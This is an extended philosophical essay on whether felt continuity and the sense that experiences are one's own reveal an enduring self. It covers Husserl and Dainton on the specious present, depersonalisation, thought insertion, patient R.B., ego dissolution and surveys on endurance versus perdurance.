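When someone sings C and then D, hearing D follow C takes more than hearing C and then hearing D. Barry Dainton's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with five people who stand in a line facing a tennis match with their eyes closed. Each in turn opens their eyes for an instant. The group has five glimpses in succession, but nobody sees anything move.

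Many philosophers conclude that people experience a short stretch of time as a whole. They call this stretch the *specious present*, a term the psychologist William James popularized. Carlos Montemayor says it lasts between half a second and three seconds. There are two main accounts of how it works.

Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, thought that a listener who hears the note D after C also has a *retention* of C, a present awareness of C as just past. When E sounds, D becomes the note just past and C moves further into the past. The listener also has some expectation of what will come next, even if only that something will. A retention can't be an echo, because an echo of C during D would sound like a chord. It isn't ordinary memory either, since C hasn't left the listener's mind. On this account, a very brief experience can present a longer stretch of time, just as a one-line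 news report can describe a long trial.

Dainton thinks the experience itself takes time. Hearing C followed by D is one experience with an earlier part and a later part, and so is hearing D followed by E. These two experiences overlap because the same hearing of D is part of both. Otherwise, the listener would seem to hear D twice. Dainton calls the relation between the parts *co-consciousness*, meaning that someone experiences them together, and he doesn't think it can be explained in simpler terms. Prosser finds the relation mysterious. He isn't sure what it would be like for two of his experiences at different times to be co-conscious, unless he was just keeping the earlier one in short-term memory.

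These accounts differ on what could last from one note to the next. If a retention is only a present state, Parfit's replica could become conscious on Mars just in time for D, with a retention of a C that he never heard. (Phillips reads Husserl as ruling this out by making a retention depend on the earlier experience itself.) On Dainton's account, the hearing of D belongs to a whole that also contains the hearing of C, and a copy of C wouldn't be enough. So experience is really unified across a second or so. But what is unified is an experience that perdures, and the account doesn't require anything to be wholly present at both notes.

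Philosophers also disagree about whether the flow we notice belongs to the notes or to our hearing of them. Michael Tye holds that when a green flash follows a red one, you experience the flashes as successive but not your experiences of them. Phillips (2014) disagrees in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, arguing that if you watch a traffic light change from amber to red, you can easily tell which of your two experiences came first. Even if Phillips is right, you can notice the order of two experiences without noticing a self that lasted through both.

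Someone who feels one moment of consciousness run into the next may be right about the flow but wrong to conclude that a single self lasted through it. Similarly, a choir can hold a note for several minutes if the singers breathe at different times. A listener who hears one unbroken note is right, and would be wrong only to conclude that one singer sang all of it. A defender of the self could object that we hear a choir from outside, whereas each of us is the one having our own experiences. But they would then have to point to something in the experience, beyond its flow, that presents its subject as lasting.

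### Why the links don't reach across a life

Bertrand Russell saw in 1915 why felt continuity doesn't gradually build up a lasting self, even though every moment runs into the next.

Write T(x, y) for "someone experiences x together with y". Suppose that the notes begin one second apart, and that a listener can experience two notes together only if they begin no more than a second and a half apart. (These numbers are invented.)

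- C and D begin one second apart, so T(C, D) is true.
- D and E begin one second apart, so T(D, E) is true.
- C and E begin two seconds apart, so T(C, E) is false.

So T, like Parfit's strong connectedness, isn't transitive. If it were, you would still be hearing the first sound you heard this morning. Retention isn't transitive either. If each moment kept everything the previous one had kept, nothing would ever fade, so retentions must run out.

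Numerical identity is transitive and felt togetherness isn't, so they can't be the same relation. This leaves open whether a short span of experience could present a self as identical throughout, because appearances of sameness can also fail to be transitive. But even if each span did, the woman would have to infer, rather than feel, that the self in one span was the self in another an hour later, because no experience of hers contains both.

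Two experiences are *linked* if a series of experiences leads from one to the other and T holds at every step. This relation is transitive, so C and E are linked through D. With steps of a second and a half, a sixteen-hour day without interruptions needs at least 38,400 of them. Linked experiences belong to one stream of consciousness, even if no one ever surveys the whole of it. Dainton says one advantage of overlap is that it explains how consciousness can be continuous for hours. It does explain this, but at any moment the listener feels only the last few seconds.

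Even an unbroken chain of experiences need not belong to one self. Fink (2013), in *Consciousness as Presence*, imagines surgeons dividing his brain while he is awake and looking at something green. The green then changes to yellow in one half of the brain and to blue in the other. Each new colour seems to follow the green, but nobody experiences the yellow together with the blue. If being linked to the same earlier experience were enough to be one self, the subject who sees yellow and the subject who sees blue would be one self with two separate streams of experience.

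### Dainton's self as a capacity

Dainton nevertheless builds a theory of the self on such chains. Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, base personal identity on relations between experiences rather than on memories, beliefs and intentions. The intuition behind this view is strong. Labukt (2023), in *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity*, asks you to close your eyes and enjoy a piece of chocolate for ten seconds. In that time, aliens could replace all your memories or give you a new body, but it is hard to see how you could be gone while the taste continued.

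The obvious difficulty is that streams of experience stop, as in dreamless sleep. In *The Phenomenal Self*, Dainton responds by treating selves as systems of capacities for experience. Capacities belong to the same self if they can contribute to one unified stream. A dreamless sleeper has no experiences, but she still has the capacity for them. If someone woke her, that capacity would produce experiences continuous with those she would have had if woken a moment earlier. On this view, the self persists through the night because the capacity for experience persists.

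A review of Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that many people have the same range of possible experiences, so this range can't show whose stream of consciousness resumes in the morning. The objection works against a test based only on the kinds of experience someone could have. Dainton can answer that two people's capacities for experience, however similar, would never produce experiences that belong to a single stream. But he then needs some fact about the sleeping brain that makes it true that last night's capacity and this morning's would have produced one stream.

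Labukt raises a harder case, in which a surgeon's mistake briefly damages the part of an anaesthetized patient's brain that produces consciousness. On Dainton and Bayne's view, the patient survives if the brain will repair itself, but not if the surgeon has to repair it, because the patient has then lost even the capacity to recover unaided. It seems absurd that needing the surgeon's help should be fatal. Dainton also offers a looser view, on which a defective capacity still counts if minor changes would restore it, but this leaves it unclear how much damage a self can survive.

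Nobody feels a capacity they aren't using. A patient who had lost the capacity for consciousness for a minute would wake up feeling exactly like one who hadn't. If Dainton is right, there is a self that lasts, but felt continuity isn't a feeling of that self. *Crossing the bridge*, Stokes's paper comparing Dainton with Strawson, similarly warns against assuming that the self we identify with in experience is what a theory of identity is about.

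In another of Labukt's cases, aliens replace the cells that produce your consciousness with perfect copies, one at a time, over ten seconds. Labukt is strongly tempted to say that you survive if you are tasting chocolate throughout, but finds the same operation worrying if you are under anaesthetic. It would be very odd if staying awake made the difference between life and death, so at least one of these reactions must be misleading. They are one philosopher's reactions, but they suggest that an unbroken flow of experience makes people more willing to *judge* that a self has lasted, even when it adds no evidence that one has.

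### Waking up

The woman of fifty has slept on more than 14,600 nights since her tenth birthday, and she may have had a general anaesthetic too. Researchers haven't established that all the sleep they class as dreamless is free of experience, but an experience she had forgotten by morning couldn't have made her sure who she was. If her belief that she is the same self depended on felt continuity, she should have some doubt each time she woke up. She has none, so something else must support the belief.

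In *The Principles of Psychology*, James imagines Peter and Paul waking in the same bed. Each remembers only his own thoughts from before he fell asleep. Peter may also know what Paul was thinking, but those thoughts lack the "warmth and intimacy" of the ones he remembers. James says this is why consciousness after a gap feels like another part of the same self. The feeling of sameness therefore comes from how Peter remembers, not from one moment flowing into another, since his last thought at night and his first in the morning are hours apart.

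The warmth explains Peter's confidence but doesn't guarantee he is right, because a transferred memory like the one Parfit gives Jane might feel just as warm.

James also discusses gaps in experience that people don't notice, as may happen under anaesthetic. He suggests that the experiences on either side can then seem to meet, much as what we see on either side of the eye's blind spot seems to join up. Felt continuity would then mislead people about how much time had passed, but not about who had the experiences.

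Strawson reports that his consciousness keeps restarting, and he denies that it flows even during the day. In the London Review of Books he says that James's image of a stream was useful when psychologists spoke of chains and bundles, but that it makes thought sound more fluent than it is. Strawson's own thinking keeps "shooting off, shorting out, spurting and stalling", though music or a fast game can give it some continuity. He believes that most people overlook the gaps in their consciousness as they overlook their blinks.

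Strawson therefore has to explain why people feel continuous during the day as well as after a night's sleep. He points to steadiness in *what* they experience. When he works in one room for an hour, his thoughts may be scattered, but the room and his body stay much the same, and this encourages the idea of a self that has been there all along. He says that he feels continuous only as an embodied human being, and that as a mental subject he feels "continually new".

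When people wake, they probably rely more on memory than on their surroundings to know who they are. Someone who comes round in an unfamiliar hospital room may not know where she is or what day it is, but she doesn't usually wonder who she is. Her body could also help explain this, since it is with her wherever she wakes. Neither explanation requires her to feel that she existed through the night.

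### Smooth or in steps

Introspection alone can't settle the disagreement between James and Strawson. Strawson considers the possibility that he creates the breaks by looking for them, and admits that we could rule this out only by observing something while it was unobserved.

Experiments haven't yet settled whether experience is continuous or a series of separate snapshots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch hold that it only appears continuous and that each snapshot covers about a tenth of a second. In 2018 White reviewed the evidence that perception comes in such snapshots. He concluded that nobody had decisively refuted the idea, but that experiments gave no consistent length for a snapshot, and that it was unclear what would mark its boundaries or carry information from one to the next.

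Some experiments show that people can feel an evenly spaced sequence that isn't there. In 1972 Geldard and Sherrick delivered five brief taps to the wrist, five to a point further up the arm, and five near the elbow. People felt a single line of evenly spaced taps running up the arm, as if a small rabbit were hopping along it. The brain must have used the later taps to determine where the earlier ones seemed to be. This illusion concerns where the taps fell, not who felt them.

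Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that introspection couldn't tell us whether a smooth experience is truly continuous. When you hear a pitch glide upwards, you notice no jumps, but that doesn't show that there are always further pitches between any two you hear. Someone who counts one, two, three skips no whole numbers, even though whole numbers come in steps. If pitch as we experience it has smallest steps, a glide could likewise go through them in order without skipping any. It would sound smooth, unlike a leap from C to F sharp, which skips the pitches between. Lee even argues that steps may fit what we notice better than true continuity does.

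The answer would matter a great deal to a theory of consciousness, but less to a theory of the self. A film can dissolve from one actor's face to another's so gradually that you never notice a break, but it has still shown you two people. Smoothness doesn't make something the same thing over time, and Hoerl's example of the jerky second hand suggests that we don't generally treat it as if it did.

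### Fink's abiding "now"

Fink traces the mistake to our sense of the present, which he thinks stays while each experience arrives and passes. He argues that time could not seem to pass unless there were a fixed point for it to pass. He identifies this "abiding sense of 'now'" with consciousness and says that we mistake it for a "me". On his view, a meditator who attends only to her breath has stopped thinking about her past and future but still feels time flow, so she still has the basic experience that people misinterpret as a self.

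James compared the specious present to a rainbow that stands still above a waterfall while the water rushes through it. Fink notes that Zahavi borrows this image for the first-personal givenness of experience and, elsewhere, for the form of the present. Fink takes this as a sign that people confuse the two.

Fink calls the self an illusion, but he thinks the error lies in how we interpret experience. He compares the self to a mirage, which he says is exactly as it appears and misleads only someone who takes it for water. In this report's terms, that is misdescription or an overreaching conclusion, because the present doesn't falsely appear as a self. His proposal has a clear advantage over any explanation based on flow, because the woman finds a "now" whenever she wakes, so a night's sleep doesn't interrupt the pattern.

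Fink's argument for a *fixed* present is weaker. You can see two boats drift apart without seeing the riverbank, and you can hear D follow C without hearing either pass a stationary point. Every experience seems present, but that doesn't show that one present persists. The word "today" appears in the newspaper every morning and refers to a different day each time. Fink has shown that our experiences are alike in seeming present, but he needs something that seems to be numerically the same in all of them. Otherwise people would have to make two mistakes, first taking many similar presents for one and then taking that one for themselves.

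Fink supports his view with the case of divided brains. He argues that if a feeling of mineness united his experiences, both streams of experience would be his after the operation. He would then be aware of both at once, so his mind wouldn't be divided. He thinks time avoids this problem because each stream has its own present. But someone who believes in mineness can say that each stream also has its own "me", so the argument refutes only the view that a single "me" continues in both.

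The "now" also can't explain why the woman identifies with one particular child, because every guest at the party had experiences that seemed present. She picks out the girl behind the cake because she remembers seeing the candles from there, and because everyone has always told her it was her birthday. The constant "now" might at most explain why, once she has picked out the girl, she imagines that the subject of the girl's experiences was just like the subject of her present ones.

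### From a song to a lifetime

While the girl listens, her experience presents one note giving way to another, and perhaps a note that lasts. Some philosophers doubt even this. Philippe Chuard argues that we have only a rapid series of static experiences and merely seem to perceive change. If he is right, felt continuity involves an illusion about change, but people could have this illusion without seeming to themselves to be selves that last.

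If the girl says afterwards that she felt one self present throughout the song, she has probably misdescribed the flow of her experience. It joined the notes without presenting a listener who was wholly there for each of them. At fifty, she needs more than that flow even to believe that she was at the party. She has to remember it and accept that the child who heard the singing is the person now remembering it. This is true if she means the human being. To conclude that a self has endured, she must also assume that something other than the human being was wholly present at the table and is wholly present now. The continuity of the song, or of her memory of it, does not by itself give her that assumption. If experience does present such a self, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by making the singing feel like *hers*.

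## Whether experiences feel like one's own, and what happens when they do not

Only the girl at the birthday party heard the singing as she heard it, so the experience was hers. That doesn't settle whether it also *felt* like hers. If ordinary experiences come with a feeling of ownership, people may get the idea of a self that has those experiences from that feeling. Much of the evidence comes from people who say they have lost this feeling.

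### Three claims about ownership

Suppose you have a headache. Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, separates three claims that philosophers often run together when they discuss how such an experience involves you:

- *For-me-ness*: you are aware of the headache in a way that nobody else can be, just by having it.
- *Me-ness*: in having the headache, you are also aware of yourself.
- *Mineness*: you are aware of the headache as your own.

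With for-me-ness, you are aware of the headache. With me-ness, you are aware of yourself, and with mineness, you are aware that you are the one who has the headache.

Guillot thinks that all conscious experience has for-me-ness, perhaps by definition. But it doesn't follow that you are always aware of yourself (me-ness). When you look at a table, the table appears to you, but you needn't appear to yourself as well. Me-ness also doesn't guarantee mineness, which is awareness of an experience as your own. A pianist may feel her fingers on the keys, her feet on the pedals and her own breathing, and so be aware of herself throughout a piece without noticing that the experience is hers.

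Guillot suspects that some common phrases hide these gaps. "First-person access" means access that only one person has, but it can sound like access *to* a person. Zahavi identifies the minimal self with the first-personal givenness of experience. This lets him move from for-me-ness to me-ness, but he then has to defend the identification separately.

### Whether ordinary experience contains the feeling

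Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, report that they aren't sure they can find anything like mineness in their own experience. They propose two tests for mineness. It must affect what an experience is like, and it must in some way present or refer to the subject. A faint hum behind everything you experienced would pass only the first test, because nothing would make it a feeling of *me* rather than, say, of *now*.

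Several familiar facts about ownership also fail these tests. Your headache is yours, but so is the activity in your liver. You know about your headache in a way that nobody else does, but that needn't add anything to how it feels. You could also be aware of an experience that belongs to you without being aware of it as yours, just as you can see the green of a caterpillar without realizing that the green belongs to a caterpillar.

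Howell and Thompson side with the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that someone absorbed in a task is conscious of the task and not of an "I". For example, a tennis player returning a serve is aware of the ball. Afterwards she may think, "I was watching the ball", and they suggest that this kind of reflection produces the sense of ownership. She already believes that every experience has exactly one owner, so she finds one whenever she checks. The child in Dennett's example makes a similar mistake in thinking that the refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever she opens the door.

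They don't conclude that ordinary experience is wholly impersonal. You see an apple from one side, and the floor looks like something you could walk on. A pain makes you want to do something about it, and you usually have a faint sense of your posture, heartbeat or hunger. These features relate the world to you without adding a separate feeling of "mine". If they give experience its personal character, losing one might make an experience seem less like yours.

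Guillot thinks that ordinary experience does contain mineness, and argues from what experience entitles us to believe. If you stroke a cat, you have a reason to judge that its fur is silky. Without further evidence, you also have a reason to judge that an experience is going on, that you exist and that the experience is yours. Someone with blindsight, who can respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where they have no visual experience, would have to *infer* that they were perceiving something. Since the two people differ only in whether they have conscious experience, Guillot concludes that how the experience feels must supply the reason, and must therefore include for-me-ness, me-ness and mineness.

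The last step is doubtful. As Howell and Thompson point out, you can also tell that an experience is happening now, but this doesn't show that experiences have a feeling of nowness. Someone who understands that she can be aware in this way only of her own experiences can call any experience she finds "mine". Having the experience justifies her judgement that it is hers, even if the experience doesn't present itself as hers.

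### The contrast argument

A feeling that never varied would be hard to notice, as people can fail to hear a refrigerator until it stops. One way to look for such a feeling is to find cases where it is missing. Gładziejewski, in *Experiencing timelessness and the phenomenology of temporal flow*, applies this method to the feeling that time passes. Ideally, one finds an experience that matches an ordinary one in every other respect but lacks that feeling. Applied to ownership, the argument is:

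1. Some people have experiences that don't feel like their own.
2. These experiences lack something that ordinary experiences have.
3. What they lack is a feeling of ownership.
4. So ordinary experiences contain a feeling of ownership.

On a rival reading, the second step fails because the abnormal state *adds* something, such as a feeling of strangeness. Walking with a stone in your shoe feels wrong, but it doesn't follow that normal walking includes a feeling of having no stone in your shoe.

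The third step can fail even if something is missing from the experience. Howell and Thompson draw a comparison with the Capgras delusion, in which a familiar face no longer brings the usual warmth. That warmth normally helps people recognize a brother, but it doesn't itself represent him *as* a brother. An experience might likewise seem alien because it lacks something other than a feeling of ownership, such as an emotion or a sense of control. The contrast argument is therefore strongest when a case differs from ordinary experience in little besides ownership.

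### Depersonalisation

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their own bodies, thoughts or emotions. Guillot quotes one patient who said of being in pain that "it feels as if it were somebody else's pain". Another, in an 1898 report, described feeling as if "it was not me walking". A third imagined life playing like a film and asked who was watching it. Guillot takes the remark about pain to show a loss of mineness, and the question about the film to show a loss of me-ness as well. For-me-ness remains, because these patients can still report their experiences directly, as nobody else could.

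The words "as if" matter because the patient doesn't believe that the pain is somebody else's. Guillot follows the philosopher Alexandre Billon in concluding that the patients' experience has changed, rather than their beliefs. If so, this resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, since the pain still seems like someone else's to a person who knows that it isn't. Patients with Cotard's syndrome go further and may say without qualification that they are dead or don't exist.

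But depersonalisation changes much more than ownership. Howell and Thompson list numbed emotions, a sense of having no body, and alienation from one's surroundings. They also mention the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran's observation that people with Cotard's syndrome can feel pain without agony. A pain that doesn't bother you might well seem less like yours, even if pain never comes with a feeling of ownership. "Somebody else's pain" is also an odd comparison, since nobody has felt another person's pain. The patient may simply have been trying to describe feeling detached.

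Billon thinks these patients are disturbed because they lack an impression they used to have, which supports the idea of a loss. But people can notice that something is missing even if they didn't feel it when it was there. If you take off a ring you have worn for twenty years, your finger feels bare, even if you didn't feel the ring the day before. The evidence Guillot cites also consists of remarks by individual patients. These remarks show that people can feel estranged from their own experiences, but they don't show what has changed.

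### Thought insertion

Some people with schizophrenia say that other people's thoughts occur in their minds. One patient described thinking that the garden looked nice, and then having the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews, who the patient said treated their mind "like a screen". Guillot suggests that such thoughts lack only mineness. The thoughts still have for-me-ness, because the patients are aware of them from the inside, and the patients' normal use of "I" suggests that they are still aware of themselves.

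This gives a closer comparison than depersonalisation does, because the same person has some thoughts that seem alien and others that seem normal. However, there are other explanations. On the most widely accepted one, the patients lack a feeling of *agency*, the sense of having produced a thought. Howell and Thompson object that many ordinary thoughts lack it too. Parents may suddenly think that something has happened to their child, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have thoughts they can't keep out, but both recognize these thoughts as their own.

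Defenders of the agency account can reply that the difference lies in how people reason. Someone with schizophrenia and someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might both lack a feeling of control over a thought, with only the first concluding that somebody else is responsible for it. Almost anyone who thinks that inserted thoughts feel odd can give the same reply, whatever they take the oddness to be.

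On a third account, which Guillot attributes to Lisa Bortolotti, the patients don't endorse or commit to the thoughts. This can't be the whole explanation either, because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often reject the content of their intrusive thoughts.

One woman's report supports both sides of the contrast argument. She said that a thought sometimes seemed to be hers, "but I don't get the feeling that it is", which suggests that something was missing. But she also described an added feeling, saying that "the feeling is that it is somebody else's". She may have been describing one feeling in two ways, and we can't tell from her words alone which description was better.

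### Patient R.B.

In 2002 a car hit R.B., a 43-year-old engineer, while he was riding his bicycle. His head injury left him with poor attention, mild difficulty with language and gaps in his memory for the days around the accident. He could remember his earlier life, but said he didn't "own" the memories. Klein and Nichols (2012) describe his case and quote him at length in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*.

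About two months after leaving hospital, when he was no longer taking pain medication, R.B. described what remembering was like. He could clearly picture himself as a child with his family at the beach in New London, but it was like looking at "a photo of someone else's vacation". He could also relive studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, but this felt like imagining something his parents had described from their college days. Other people confirmed that the events he recalled had happened, and R.B. never doubted that they were part of his life. He felt that he owned the *fact* that he had a degree from MIT, as well as all the memories he had formed since the injury.

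His sense of ownership returned one memory at a time, in no order he could make out. He might feel that one memory was his own but not another connected with it. After about eight months, all his memories felt like his own.

R.B.'s case is closer to the ideal contrast than either psychiatric condition. While he was recovering, some of his memories from before the accident felt like his and others didn't. General numbness would not easily explain this, since it should have affected them all. He also said that he would suddenly think of a past event and "own" it, which fits the idea that he had lost something. But strangeness can also vanish suddenly. If you repeat a word until it sounds like nonsense, it may sound normal again a minute later, and you wouldn't say it had regained a feeling of normality that all your other words have.

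Klein and Nichols propose that the brain normally adds a special representation of "I" to a remembered scene, in the place for whoever had the experience. They think R.B.'s injury disrupted this process for memories from before the accident, though they can't explain why it still worked for new ones. If they are right, mineness is separable from the rest of a memory. They add that R.B. was a real case of something like Parfit's quasi-memories, since he recalled events accurately but not as events he had lived through.

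They also think that the case refutes Reid, who held that nobody can remember an event without being convinced that they existed at the time. This is less clear, because R.B. did have that conviction. He suggested that it came from how well the memories fitted together and led up to the present. He lacked a feeling that should have made such reasoning unnecessary.

Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, denies that R.B.'s memories were ordinary except for their lack of mineness. She criticizes Klein and Nichols for borrowing R.B.'s word "ownership" without analysing it, and for writing as if nothing else about the memories was unusual. R.B.'s own description supports her, since he said that remembering MIT had "the feeling of imagining" and didn't feel like something that had really been part of his life. Perhaps his memories no longer felt like records of real events, and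 so could hardly have felt like records of his own past. Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, replies to Roache that R.B.'s condition needs to be interpreted in the light of current theory and evidence about memory.

R.B.'s case also calls for caution for simpler reasons. He is one man with a brain injury, and Klein and Nichols know of no earlier documented case quite like his. His relatives or friends could confirm that he had been at the beach, but not how it felt to remember it. He made some of his remarks looking back on the whole recovery, so they depend on his memory of how his memories used to feel.

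### Losing the sense of self in drug states and meditation

People who take psychedelic drugs or meditate intensively sometimes say that they were conscious but no longer felt like anyone. Researchers call this *ego dissolution* and usually measure it with questionnaires. In the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, which Nour and colleagues published in 2016, people rate how strongly they agree with statements about their self dissolving and about feeling at one with the universe. Another questionnaire, the 5D-ASC, has separate scales for a frightening loss of self and for a blissful sense of boundlessness. Both record how people describe their experience. Brain scans would also depend on such descriptions, because researchers would first have to check any sign of ego dissolution in the brain against them.

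The descriptions vary widely. Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia, compares her mind in one such episode to a sand castle sliding away in the surf. Sights, sounds and thoughts no longer fit together, and her father, who was with her, noticed nothing. A 17-year-old who took the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT felt broken down into nothingness and thought he was dead, though he still perceived his surroundings. Meditators in a 2013 study by Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues described a sense of expansion and weaker boundaries around their bodies.

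These reports don't all describe a loss of ownership. Someone who feels that her body has no edges may still feel her body, and so keep some me-ness. Saks describes a different loss, that of the unity of experience. A questionnaire that combines feelings of dissolving and oneness into a single score therefore can't show that people have lost mineness in particular. Psychedelics also alter perception, emotion and attention, so drug states are even further from the ideal contrast than depersonalisation is.

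A practised meditator can stay calm and alert, which may make meditation a more promising case, but it might still not show that all ordinary experience contains mineness. Howell and Thompson suggest that meditation recovers the impersonal character that experience has before anyone reflects on it. On this view, the meditator has stopped claiming her experiences for herself rather than removed a feeling of ownership, and her experience is now like the tennis player's. The contrast would then be between reflecting and not reflecting.

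### Remembering an episode in which you were absent

Metzinger raises a puzzle about these reports. If no self was present during an episode, it's hard to see how anyone could later remember it as something that happened to her. Her report therefore seems to imply that a self was present.

Sascha Fink takes up this puzzle separately from his earlier account of the abiding "now". He thinks that it depends on three assumptions:

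- During the episode, the person's feeling of self disappears.
- Each person has only one self, or one mechanism for thinking about themselves.
- That mechanism always produces a feeling of self.

If all three are true, the mechanism can't be working when the feeling has gone. The person then can't register the episode as her own, and shouldn't be able to report it later.

She might add herself to the memory afterwards. Fink gives the example of a photograph of himself as a small child in his uncle's arms. He knows from the photograph that this happened to him, and in time he might seem to remember it. But if people edit their memories in this way, nobody can tell whether the original experience lacked a self or the memory is wrong about that too.

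R.B.'s case gives a further reason for this worry. His day at the beach presumably felt ordinary to him as a child, yet decades later the memory didn't feel like his. So a memory can lack a feeling of ownership even if the original experience had one. Similarly, someone who remembers a drug experience as selfless might have had a sense of self at the time that is missing from her memory.

Fink allows that some people who report selfless experiences are speaking loosely, lying or deluded. He doubts that this explains every report, because they have so much in common and come from such different settings. He considers three ways the reports could describe real experiences.

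One proposal is that people have several feelings of self, perhaps as a body, as a thinker and as a person among other people. Someone could lose one of these feelings and still have enough of the others to remember the episode. Fink objects that this posits too many feelings, and that we would then have to explain why we ordinarily seem to be one self.

Fink prefers the idea that the feeling of self expands until it includes everything in consciousness. Nothing is then left to contrast with the self, so a person might say either that she was everything or that she had vanished. He suggests that her description depends on what she was attending to. If she was absorbed in the veins of a leaf, she might look for herself afterwards, fail to find the usual boundaries and conclude that she had gone. If she was attending to her body, she would feel herself spreading outwards. Researchers could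 test this by directing people's attention during a session. Fink also cites a 2018 study by Preller and colleagues, which found that LSD increases connectivity mainly among brain areas for sensation and movement. This fits his idea, but it doesn't show that more of the world felt like part of the person.

The remaining possibility is that there never was a feeling of self. People in these episodes would then be discovering something about all their experience, and only their beliefs would change. This would support Siderits and Prinz, who think that people misdescribe ordinary experience. It also explains how people can report the episodes, since they can think about themselves without having a feeling of self. But it doesn't easily explain why the episodes are so dramatic. Learning that you had misdescribed your experience might be a shock, but it wouldn't obviously make sights and sounds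 stop fitting together, as they did for Saks.

Fink argues that only one of these explanations can be right, because such a basic feature of consciousness shouldn't vary much from person to person. But schizophrenia, a drug and years of meditation could disrupt the feeling of self in different ways, even if that feeling is the same in everyone. His preferred explanation fits the meditators who felt themselves expand better than it fits Saks, who felt herself fall apart.

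The contradiction can be resolved more simply by giving up the assumption that thinking about yourself always produces a feeling of self. In Guillot's terms, an experience could have for-me-ness without me-ness. The person would be aware of colours and sounds, and could remember them, without being aware of herself in the experience. When she later says, "I had an experience without a self", "I" refers to the human being who was lying on the couch the whole time. Her statement is coherent, though her memory of the experience may be unreliable.

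### Mine now and mine then

Even if the contrast argument succeeds, it may show very little about a *lasting* self. The feeling that this headache is mine doesn't include a feeling that I existed yesterday. Every subject in Parfit's relay could have that feeling about its own experiences. Depersonalisation and thought insertion mostly concern present experiences, so they could at best reveal a feeling that one's present experiences are one's own.

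R.B.'s case comes closest to connecting ownership with persistence, because the experiences he disowned were in the past. If you feel that a childhood experience was yours, you feel that you existed in childhood. Klein and Nichols say that R.B. lost the sense of being numerically identical with the person in his memories. The loss also affected his emotions. He wasn't unhappy about being unable to walk after the accident, because it felt as if he were learning for the first time. He knew that he had once been able to walk, but "it wasn't 'me' who once could walk".

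However, R.B. still believed that he had persisted. When Klein interviewed him, he said he had "no identity problem". After a cardiac arrest, another patient, D.B., couldn't recall a single event from his past. He still knew what his character was like, but he was unaware that he *had* a past. R.B.'s unowned memories, together with what he knew about his life, may have been enough for him to believe that he had persisted.

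The sense of having lasted may not come only from memories of particular events, though. Klein and Nichols also mention a man whom Gustav Störring described in 1936. His awareness of each thought and perception reportedly faded within about a second, yet he still felt that he continued over time. They suggest that this feeling came from knowing his own character. If so, people can feel that they have lasted without feeling that any particular past experience was theirs.

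Suppose Klein and Nichols are right and R.B. regained a feeling that presented him as the child on the beach. That feeling would present numerical identity, but it needn't present him as *enduring*, since a person who perdures is also the same person throughout. It would be accurate, because R.B. was the child on the beach. It would be an illusion only if it also presented a separate, inner owner as having been there. R.B. mentioned no such owner when he described getting his memories back. He said that a past event had become something "'I' had done and experienced".

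## What people believe and report about lasting selves, unchanging cores and life stories

R.B. is one man, and most of the philosophers in this dispute report only on themselves, but their theories are about people in general. Hume thinks people ordinarily believe something in them stays unchanged, and Velleman thinks people ordinarily seem to themselves to endure. Researchers have looked into such claims by asking non-philosophers, mostly about what they believe and only occasionally about how things seem to them.

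### Enduring and perduring universes

Philosophers often assume that most people think things endure. *Is Endurantism the Folk Friendly View of Persistence?* describes two online experiments that tested this assumption and the further claim that things *seem* to endure. Participants read about Universe A, where things endure, and Universe B, where they perdure, and saw diagrams of a woman called Suzy lasting in each way. They then answered true-or-false comprehension questions, such as whether people in a given universe are "collections of short-lived persons".

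The researchers used a two-line illusion like the Müller-Lyer figure to explain how seeming differs from believing. Participants chose which of two universes they thought was more like ours, and then which one seemed more like ours. They could answer that both seemed equally like ours only on the second question.

| | Experiment 1 (189 people) | Experiment 2 (156 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Things seem to endure | 44% | 46% |
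| Things seem to perdure | 36% | 32% |
| Both seem equally likely | 20% | 22% |
| Believe that things endure | 52% | 61% |
| Believe that things perdure | 48% | 39% |

The lean towards enduring is smaller than the paper's statistics may suggest. The test of how things seem compared the three answers with an even three-way split, so part of the result came from how few people chose "equally". Among the rest, 84 participants in the first experiment chose the enduring universe and 68 the perduring one. If people were evenly divided between the two, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in five. In the second experiment the numbers were 72 and 50, and such a gap would occur about one time in twenty.

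Almost everyone who looks at the Müller-Lyer figure says the same line looks longer. If experience presented things as enduring just as plainly, participants should have agreed much more than they did. The paper concludes that the claim about experience is probably false, and that people's experience may not incline them strongly either way.

However, the researchers excluded most of the people they recruited (895 of 1,084 in the first experiment and 554 of 710 in the second), mainly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Those who remained may be unusually thoughtful, and some may still have been confused, since three right answers out of four were enough to pass each set of questions. Someone guessing would pass both sets in the second experiment about one time in ten. Random answers push results towards an even split, so guessing could hide a real majority. But the first experiment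 had two more sets of questions, so only about one guesser in a hundred would pass them all, and its participants were more evenly divided about what they believed. Guessing is therefore probably not the main reason for the near-even split.

The answers about how things seem may be reports of belief. People were asked which universe they "*think* seems more like our universe" straight after they were asked what they believed. Among those who picked a side, 55% in the first experiment said that things seem to endure and 52% said they believed it. In the second, the figures were 59% and 61%. These totals are consistent with people believing what experience presents to them, but also with people giving their opinion twice.

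The questions were also about the universe in general, with Suzy and a toaster as examples, and participants were not asked whether they themselves seemed to endure. Velleman could accept every number in the table and still hold that oneself seems to last in a different way from a toaster. In the second experiment, participants read a description of change and then said how things would seem to Suzy "in her experience": 36% favoured enduring, 30% perduring and 34% both equally. That question is closer to the dispute about the self, but participants had to guess at someone else's experience.

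The experiments bear more directly on Prosser's view that seeing something change involves it seeming to endure. On that view, people should find it harder to imagine things seeming to change in a perduring universe, where nothing endures. But 86% of those asked about the perduring universe said that things seem to change there, compared with 70% of those asked about the enduring one.

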